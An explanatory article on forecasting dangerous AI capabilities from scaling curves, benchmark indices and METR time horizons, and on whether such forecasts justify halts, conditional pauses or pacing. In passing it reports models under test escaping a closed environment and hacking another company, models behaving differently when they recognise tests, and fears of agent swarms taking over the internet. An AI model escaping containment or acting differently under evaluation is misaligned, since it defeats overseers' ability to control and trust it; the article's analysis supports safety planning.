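# Extrapolating scaling curves to predict dangerous AI capabilities, and whether such forecasts can justify a halt

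## What do these forecasts predict, and from what?

Researchers extrapolate scaling curves to forecast what future artificial intelligence (AI) models will be able to do. They plot the performance of existing models against the resources that went into them, or against their release dates, then fit a line or curve to the points and extend it past the last one. For safety, the forecast of interest is when a model will first be able to do something that could cause severe harm, made early enough for somebody to act. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to propose limits on their own progress that would rest on measurements of this kind, so the reliability of the curves now matters a good deal.

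### What goes on the graph

Computers train a modern language model by adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, as they process an enormous amount of text. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's *training compute*, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A single Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP if it runs at full capacity for a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about as many as half a million A100s could perform in a week.

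During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text by assigning a probability to every candidate. *Loss* (or log-perplexity) measures how bad these predictions are on average, so lower is better. If a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four, its uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Its perplexity is then 4, and its loss is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. Researchers measure loss on text that the model has not seen in training, so that memory alone cannot produce a good result.

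Loss does not directly measure whether a model can write a working program, so testers use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks can be exam questions, programming jobs or practice break-ins on a dummy computer system. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to data from many models, that gives the loss or the benchmark score as a function of compute, data or model size. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces the name to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. *Extrapolation* means applying such a formula outside the range of the data it was fitted to.

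Most of these graphs have a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. For example, £1,000 earning a little over 7% a year doubles every ten years. On an ordinary scale the balance curves upwards ever more steeply, but on a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, which we can extend with a ruler to £64,000 after sixty years. That forecast assumes the bank will keep paying the same rate, and we can't learn from the line whether it will. Bengio and colleagues cite a case where the growth rate did change. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, for practical reasons that nobody could have found in the speed records.

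### Which abilities count as dangerous

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could enable severe harm, and a *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which new precautions, or a halt, are supposed to apply. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists six abilities. To be included, an ability had to carry a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, unless somebody took difficult countermeasures. Two of the six concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, one concerns mass persuasion, and one is the ability to automate AI research.

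Discussion since then has mostly centred on cyberattack, biological weapons, automated AI research and loss of human control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models under test had escaped their closed environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's systems (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

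People fear automated AI research, which hurts nobody directly, because it would speed up the arrival of everything else on the list and because each improvement could help produce the next. It is the one danger that 1,171 employees of AI companies singled out in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement.

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Because this is an outcome rather than an ability, testers look for the skills that would make it possible, such as working for long periods without supervision or telling a test apart from real use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems still lacked the necessary skills. But by September, Anthropic's chief executive worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (systems that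 act on their own over many steps) might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Testing a model only when it is finished can be too late, partly because safeguards take longer to build than models. Karnofsky's examples, all open problems at the end of 2024, are models that reliably refuse harmful requests, parameter files that even a determined thief with inside help cannot steal, and dependable ways of spotting a model that works against its operators. Some of the danger also comes before release. The models in OpenAI's July incident were in an internal evaluation, and one of them had not yet reached the public. A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before it begins, as Heim and Koessler point out, so it can have security in place on the first day. Society needs time to prepare as well. After the incident, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief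 executive, spoke of slowing down so that society could "harden around these new capability levels".

### Four links between a curve and a decision

An argument that runs from a scaling curve to a halt joins four claims:

1. More resources will produce a lower loss.
2. A lower loss will produce higher scores on tests of ability.
3. Higher scores will mean real danger outside the test.
4. That danger will be reason enough to stop.

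Heim and Koessler describe the first three claims as a chain of imperfect correlations and conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Any one of the four claims can be false while the others are true.

The best-supported forecasts predict a model's overall loss from the resources used to train it. Researchers can do this before training begins, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings. But each scaling law describes one training recipe, and recipes improve. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. Loss also has a floor, because no reader could predict text perfectly. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that nobody knows where the floor lies. As models approach it,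 progress in loss will appear to slow, but each small gain will correspond to a larger gain in ability.

**From loss to measured ability.** Predicting a model's abilities from its loss is difficult. Pachocki lists the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps, had a loss of about 0.91, and models with striking abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics had losses below 0.8. The progression is orderly in hindsight, but Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand which ability would appear at which loss.

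Ability can also rise while loss stays flat. Training a model to write out its reasoning before it answers makes it far more capable without lowering its loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), read the same figures and noticed that GPT-5.2 scored about as well as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. A forecaster who in 2023 had predicted GPT-5.2's loss exactly would have foreseen almost none of the improvement in ability. Forecasts of average performance can also miss rare failures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a model whose average performance improves smoothly while it still fails catastrophically on rare, safety-critical cases, and recommends running stress tests alongside any scaling prediction.

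Test results are an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. They overstate its ability when the questions have leaked into the training data, or when laboratory tasks are tidier than real ones. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent whose working code still needed considerable human effort before a project could use it. Test results understate ability when a model recognises that it is in a test and behaves differently, which has become more common. Danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how capable they are, and whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. In Karnofsky's example, a model that is very good at fraud may cause a few early incidents, after which banks spend more on detection, perhaps with the same sort of AI, and the damage stays limited; there is no such quick remedy for a released pathogen.

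No measurement can settle what to do about a predicted danger. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still reach different conclusions. For example, a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation differently without either being wrong about the facts. They also note that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening gives a decision-maker little information about whether a given action would change that chance. So a person could accept that a dangerous model is coming and still oppose a halt because they think it would cost too much or would not help.

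### Compute or calendar

Forecasters use two different horizontal axes, and the choice commits them to different assumptions.

A forecast based on training compute estimates how large a training run would have to be for a model to reach a given level of capability. It assumes that training methods stay roughly the same, so that the next model differs from the last mainly in scale. Better methods break that assumption, and so does *post-training*, the further training that follows the main text-prediction phase. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would, though the usual compute count leaves them out. Predicting a date also requires a forecast of when a company will carry out a run that large. Compute has the advantage that developers choose how much to use, and outsiders such as data centre owners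 can check the amount.

Forecasts that plot capability against release date use time as a proxy for compute, methods, money and staff combined. This is convenient because companies keep many of those details secret, but it assumes that the whole mixture will keep improving at the same rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) shows how much such forecasts depend on that assumption. The time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI agents can complete, grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and so did OpenAI's research compute. On a logarithmic plot, both were nearly straight lines with nearly the same slope, so the historical data alone cannot show what would happen to the time horizon if compute growth changed.

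Whitfill and colleagues modeled progress in methods as dependent on the compute available for experiments. In their model, if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. When they used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the predicted date at which an agent would have an even chance of completing a one-month task moved from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% chance of success, the delay was seven years.

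The authors present these as illustrations. Their model excludes, by assumption, the possibility that AI takes over the research and speeds it up without a matching increase in compute. That may be starting to happen. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. A straight line through release dates can therefore give a forecast that is too early if chips run short first, or too late if research speeds up first.

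Some forecasts predict capabilities from a model's loss rather than from compute or dates. OpenAI's Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

### Halt, conditional pause and pacing

A *halt* stops the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition holds. A *conditional pause* is a halt that the parties agree on in advance and that begins only if a stated event occurs. *Pacing* slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. People often use these words interchangeably, which causes many needless arguments.

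Karnofsky gives the standard form of the conditional pause, in which safeguards Y must be in place if a model has capability X, and the developer will delay release or further development if necessary. In the version Pachocki proposes, developers would agree not to pass a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

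Amodei asks for pacing, but says this "does not mean halting model training". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The employees' statement is more cautious still. In it, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The Decoder noted at the time, in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, that the statement called for neither a stop nor a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), also distinguished getting ready to act from acting now. CNN's headline for Gold's story nonetheless described the employees as calling for a slowdown.

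The three measures also need different things from a forecast. Justifying a halt today requires showing that the danger is close, which takes all four links. A conditional pause can rest on a measurement made when the time comes, so the forecast only has to show that the trigger will trip well before the danger arrives. Pacing mainly requires a way to measure speed that rival companies will accept.

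## How is a capability threshold read off a curve of training compute?

A capability threshold is usually a score. A company might decide, for example, that it needs new precautions once a model can complete 80% of a set of hacking tasks. Forecasters fit a curve from training compute to loss, or from compute to the score itself, and then work backwards from the threshold to an amount of compute, measured in FLOP.

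### From compute to loss

The compute-to-loss curve has the longest record. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and predicts). They estimated training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

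They found that loss fell along a power law:

L = (C<sub>0</sub> / C)<sup>0.05</sup>

C<sub>0</sub> is a constant that depends on the data. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line, and it is shallow because the exponent is small. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The literature survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists an exponent near 0.05 for nearly every study that fitted a pure power law of this sort.

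A pure power law heads towards zero loss, which no model can reach. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but wrote that the trend would have to flatten eventually. Later researchers added a floor:

L(C) = a·C<sup>−b</sup> + c

Here c is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses, while a and b set how large the rest of the loss is and how quickly it shrinks. When the loss is far above c, the two formulas give almost the same values, so experiments with small models are a poor way to estimate c.

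Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the two things that compute buys, which are a bigger model and more reading. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

E is the lowest possible loss, that of an ideal predictor. The middle term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the last term is the extra loss from its limited training text.

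Hoffmann and colleagues' main finding was that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would build a model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. The disagreement arose partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used mostly small models and the same training schedule regardless of how much text a model was trained on.

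The program used to fit the 2022 formula stopped before it reached the best answer, as *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports and the original team confirmed. The formula's error ranges were so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs. For the 2024 paper, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The new fit puts the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69.

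For a model of Chinchilla's size, the correction raises the predicted loss only from 1.92 to 1.97. But if a safety agreement set its threshold at a loss of 1.80, the two formulas would give very different forecasts. Under the original, a developer would reach 1.80 with about 150 times Chinchilla's compute, if model size and training text grew in proportion. Under the corrected formula, no amount of compute would be enough, because 1.80 is below the floor. The corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03, though, so even the better fit leaves open whether a loss of 1.80 is possible.

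### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The method's best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the formula with a floor to smaller models trained in the same way, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began and used no partial results from it. The final loss, which OpenAI measured on its own code, was very close to the curve.

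OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It used a different power law, in which the average of −log(pass rate) shrinks as α·C<sup>−k</sup>. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated the results for each group from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The prediction was close for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI shows in a chart. Predictions for most of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

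The coding forecast worked partly because OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. It did this because a pass rate very close to zero is hard to estimate. The restriction is awkward for forecasting dangerous abilities, since the tasks of most concern are often ones that small models never complete.

The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds, regardless of how the bet turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still. GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" and said it planned to register forecasts for more abilities before future training runs.

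Outsiders could not have made this forecast or repeated it afterwards, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, and the charts show every other model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's.

### From compute to a score

A score cannot rise past 100%, so a straight line through scores must fail sooner or later. Most forecasters use an S-shaped curve called the logistic, which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. To fit it, they convert the score p into *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds are zero at a score of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Then they fit a straight line:

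ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β·log<sub>10</sub>C

The slope β is the amount by which log-odds rise with each tenfold increase in compute. The same rise in log-odds raises the probability much more in the middle of the curve than at the ends. One unit of log-odds takes a model from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%.

A forecaster can also use a model's loss to estimate the threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that loss predicts scores on downstream tasks, though on some tasks scores improve only once the loss falls below a certain value. Combining this relation with a formula that relates loss to compute gives the compute needed for a chosen score. The paper warns that these trends may not continue for larger models.

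Both routes give noisier results when the models come from different developers, who get different amounts of ability out of the same compute. In a 2024 study of benchmark predictability that much later work builds on, Owen fitted S-shaped curves to public models from many developers. Developers often train a small model on far more text than Hoffmann's law recommends, because small models take less compute to run. To correct for this source of noise, Owen replaced such a model's true compute with the smallest amount that would give the same loss.

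Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used that correction when they measured how large the errors are. They took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, fitted curves to the older models, and predicted the scores of the best newer ones. They predicted these scores either directly from compute or release date, or by first predicting an intermediate measure. This was either a general-ability score calculated from other benchmarks or an Elo rating, which is based on people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer.

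| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through an Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through a general-ability score | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The figures are root-mean-square errors, a type of average that gives extra weight to large misses, and 0.1 means ten percentage points. Predicting the score directly from compute misses by about twelve points. The best method starts from the release date and misses by about eight. Few models were at the frontier in each period, so these averages are noisy, and I would not read much into the gap between 0.119 and 0.125.

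Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far ahead a scaling curve can predict in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training. They gave the models mathematics problems, hid the result of the model trained with the most compute, and predicted it from the others. They then repeated the forecast, each time leaving out more of the models with the most compute. The forecasts were reliable as long as the largest remaining model had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Below that, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable. OpenAI had forecast across a factor of a thousand in compute, but with selected problems and a training process it had designed to be predictable.

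The number of attempts allowed per problem also changes the curve. With one attempt, Schaeffer and colleagues' fitted curve levels off well short of a perfect score, but with about a hundred it no longer levels off. With 10,000, the reliable range shrinks from a factor of a hundred to about thirty. Someone trying to break into a computer system can often retry as many times as they like, so a forecast based on single attempts could predict that the danger will arrive later than it does.

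### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Models turn compute into ability at different rates, so forecasters need a way to compare them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes one that requires no model training. The researchers used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying scores from which they could reconstruct the results of 77 public models, from 21 families, on a set of standard tests. Three such scores accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% by itself.

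Within one family of models, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same amount of compute, but the researchers could use the same S-shaped curve for every family to predict a model's result on a harder task from its underlying scores.

To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of the 30 stronger ones on tasks where other researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability. The predictions were accurate even when the weaker models scored barely above chance, whereas predictions made directly from compute were much worse. They also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents from those of weaker models. They published their formulas in advance, in May 2024, and these still worked for 20 more models they had collected by September, including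 Meta's largest, Llama 3.1-405B.

Pimpale and colleagues point out that the method needs a model's scores on the ordinary tests before it can estimate the score on the hard one, so somebody must already have trained and tested models from that family. The method can screen finished models with few resources, to decide which ones should get a resource-intensive test for dangerous abilities. To predict when a model that nobody has built will reach the threshold, a forecaster also has to extrapolate the general-ability score.

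Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale for that purpose, which Epoch AI now publishes in updated form as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The difficulty is that benchmarks wear out. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score zero on today's hardest mathematics tests, and recent models all get nearly full marks on the old ones, so no single test covers the whole period. Ho and colleagues gave every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, on the same scale, and fitted them all together:

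log-odds of the score = slope × (ability − difficulty)

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope, which is steep if its tasks are about equally hard. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that took different benchmarks can be compared if enough other models took both. The whole ability scale could shift or stretch without changing any predicted score, so Ho and colleagues fixed its zero and unit with WinoGrande, a test of common sense in language.

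On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit used no dates or compute figures, so the steady rise was not built into it. The researchers extended the trend to an ability of about 4.4 by October 2028, roughly three more steps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and call this a naive forecast. The same extrapolation made as if in September 2024 came out slightly too low, because the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared that month.

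Epoch AI has since rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the new scale, 0.55 of the old units is about 13 points. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, and Epoch AI estimated growth since the first reasoning models at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. So the rate behind the 2028 forecast has held up so far.

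To find the ability needed for a score p on a benchmark, a forecaster inverts the index formula, dividing the log-odds of p by the benchmark's slope and adding its difficulty. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost no model has done well on them and the data come from the flat bottom of the curve. If so, a threshold on a very hard test will look further away than it is. A single index also doesn't show differences between skills. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their index score implied, and worse on one that involved images. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch AI also publishes an index just for cybersecurity, which would be a better basis for a threshold about hacking.

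### Working backwards from score to date

Suppose a developer's last two models were trained with 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and solved 20% and 40% of the tasks in a hacking test. The developer wants to know when its models will reach 80%. These numbers are invented.

1. The log-odds of 20% are −1.39 and those of 40% are −0.41. The compute rose tenfold between the two models, so the slope is 0.98 per tenfold increase.
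2. The log-odds of 80% are +1.39, which is 1.79 above the second model. Dividing by 0.98 gives 1.83 tenfold increases.
3. Multiplying 10<sup>26</sup> by 10<sup>1.83</sup> gives about 6.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.
4. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is 0.70 tenfold increases a year. Dividing 1.83 by 0.70 gives 2.6 years after the second model.

Only the fivefold rate in the last step is a real number. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% range 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The run in the example would be about thirteen times larger.

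The next table changes one ingredient of the invented example at a time.

| What changes | Compute needed for the threshold (FLOP) | Years until then |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.6 |
| Slope is 1.3 | 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.0 |
| Slope is 0.7 | 3.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 3.7 |
| Compute grows 6× a year | 6.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.3 |
| Compute grows 4× a year | 6.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 3.0 |
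| Compute grows 2.5× a year | 6.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 4.6 |
| Threshold is 50%, not 80% | 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.6 |
| A tenth of the tasks are impossible | 1.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's power law replaces the S-curve | 3.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 3.6 |

The slopes of 0.7 and 1.3 are plausible. If the test had 100 independent tasks, chance alone would give the slope a standard error of about 0.32, so both values are about one standard error from 0.98. With 400 tasks, the standard error would halve. Longer tests could improve many forecasts of this type.

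The problem in the last row is more worrying because a longer test would not fix it. The logistic curve and the power law that OpenAI used for its coding forecast both pass exactly through the two invented points, but they give dates a year apart. Only a third model, much further up the curve, could show which is right, and by then there would be less time to act.

Converted into time, Pimpale and colleagues' typical error of twelve percentage points is large compared with a forecast of 2.6 years. If the run of 6.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP scored 68% instead of the predicted 80%, the threshold would be almost another year away. If it scored 92%, the developer would have crossed the threshold about a year and a half earlier.

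The 2.5× row matches the rate at which the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing, according to Epoch AI. Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the supply by taking a larger share of it, which cannot go on forever. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the top companies' growth may depend much more directly on how fast the world makes chips.

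### When the calculation holds

The arithmetic assumes that training methods stay roughly the same, and reasoning models broke that assumption. When Epoch AI fitted different curves to the history of AI capabilities, the best fit was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several changes had come within a few months, including much heavier use of reinforcement learning in post-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler could still argue for ignoring post-training compute, which was usually about 1% of the total. They also said scaling laws gave no empirical basis for including it.

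Even without a break of that kind, compute accounts for only part of the improvement. In the three families of Llama models for which Ho and colleagues had enough data, a tenfold increase in compute raised ability by about 0.39 units on average. If compute grows 5× a year, that adds 0.27 units a year, half of the observed 0.55. Most of the rest comes from better methods. Ho and colleagues' central estimate, which is very uncertain, is that these cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold each year. At that rate, the time in the example falls from 2.6 years to 1.2.

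The test conditions also have to stay the same. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of real software repairs with a few simple tools, and it solved about 33% of them. Another team built a more elaborate set-up around the same model and solved 62% without any further training. At the slope in the invented example, a gain that large would otherwise take about seventeen times the training compute.

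Some benchmarks contain faulty questions, which cause a different error by capping the score that even the most able model can reach. In the table, faults in a tenth of the tasks would move the example's date from 2.6 years to 3.2. Multiple-choice tests have a floor, since guessing among four options already gives 25%. Fitting an ordinary S-curve from 0 to 100% to such a test gives the wrong slope.

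Finally, the forecast needs enough models with known compute near the threshold. The invented example is just inside the limit that Schaeffer and colleagues found, because its threshold is at 67 times the compute of the largest model. If the slope is really 0.7, the threshold is at 363 times, well outside that limit. Ho and colleagues, citing Owen, note that forecasting is especially hard before a test's scores reach the steep part of the curve.

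For outsiders, compute figures are now scarcer than capability measurements. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled public records for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. All 35 open-weight models (those anybody can download) had a compute estimate but no METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including all of those released in 2026.

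Costa could draw a smooth line through the seven, but warned that it does not show whether compute, better methods, data or a change in testing caused the rise. The gaps are also not random, since they depend on what companies decide to disclose. Pimpale and colleagues had already run into the same problem in 2025. When they moved from back-testing to forecasting what AI agents would be able to do, they used release dates instead of compute.

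## How do forecasts based on release dates work?

Release dates are public, so forecasters can plot nearly every model's ability against its release date. The best-known forecast of this type comes from METR. It expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human experts' working time, that the model has a given chance (usually 50%) of completing.

### Timing people, then testing models

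METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a program that checks the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. A statistical re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), reports that METR typically collects about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

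The shortest tasks, such as answering a question about a programming language, take seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a task that takes about eight hours, in which a programmer must speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by rewriting part of it to run on a graphics chip.

METR then has an AI agent attempt each of the same tasks six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The agent's working time doesn't count, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people.

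Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so METR fits a downward-sloping logistic curve for each model:

log-odds of success = α − β·log<sub>2</sub>(task length)

A more able model has a higher α. The slope β is the amount by which the log-odds of success drop each time the task length doubles. Log-odds are zero at a success rate of 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup>. METR's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are 1.39.

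The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's summary of the best public models in early 2026, which gave about 12 hours at 50% and about 1.5 hours at 80%. That is three halvings, so β is about 0.46. If the same curve holds that far, such a model would complete about 15% of the tasks that take a person a working month. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the model fails some tasks much shorter than its time horizon and completes some much longer ones.

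A 50% success rate could mean that a model always solves half the tasks of a given length, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running a model again on the same task therefore adds little information, and making the estimate much more precise requires new tasks.

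### The doubling time

METR plots each leading model's time horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the steady growth isn't built into the method. In March 2025, METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

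In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This table compares the doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
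| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is partly automatic, because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. So changing the tasks alone raised the implied growth since 2023 from less than fivefold a year to about sevenfold.

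The next table shows METR's estimates for some of the leading models. The first four are from the January release.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
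| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

### Running out of long tasks

The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves. If a model solves nearly everything, the fitted curve could cross 50% at almost any greater task length.

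According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. The revised set had more long tasks, 31 in all, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. The hardest took about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14½ hours to about eight or 20.

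When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It added no later models to that version of the chart.

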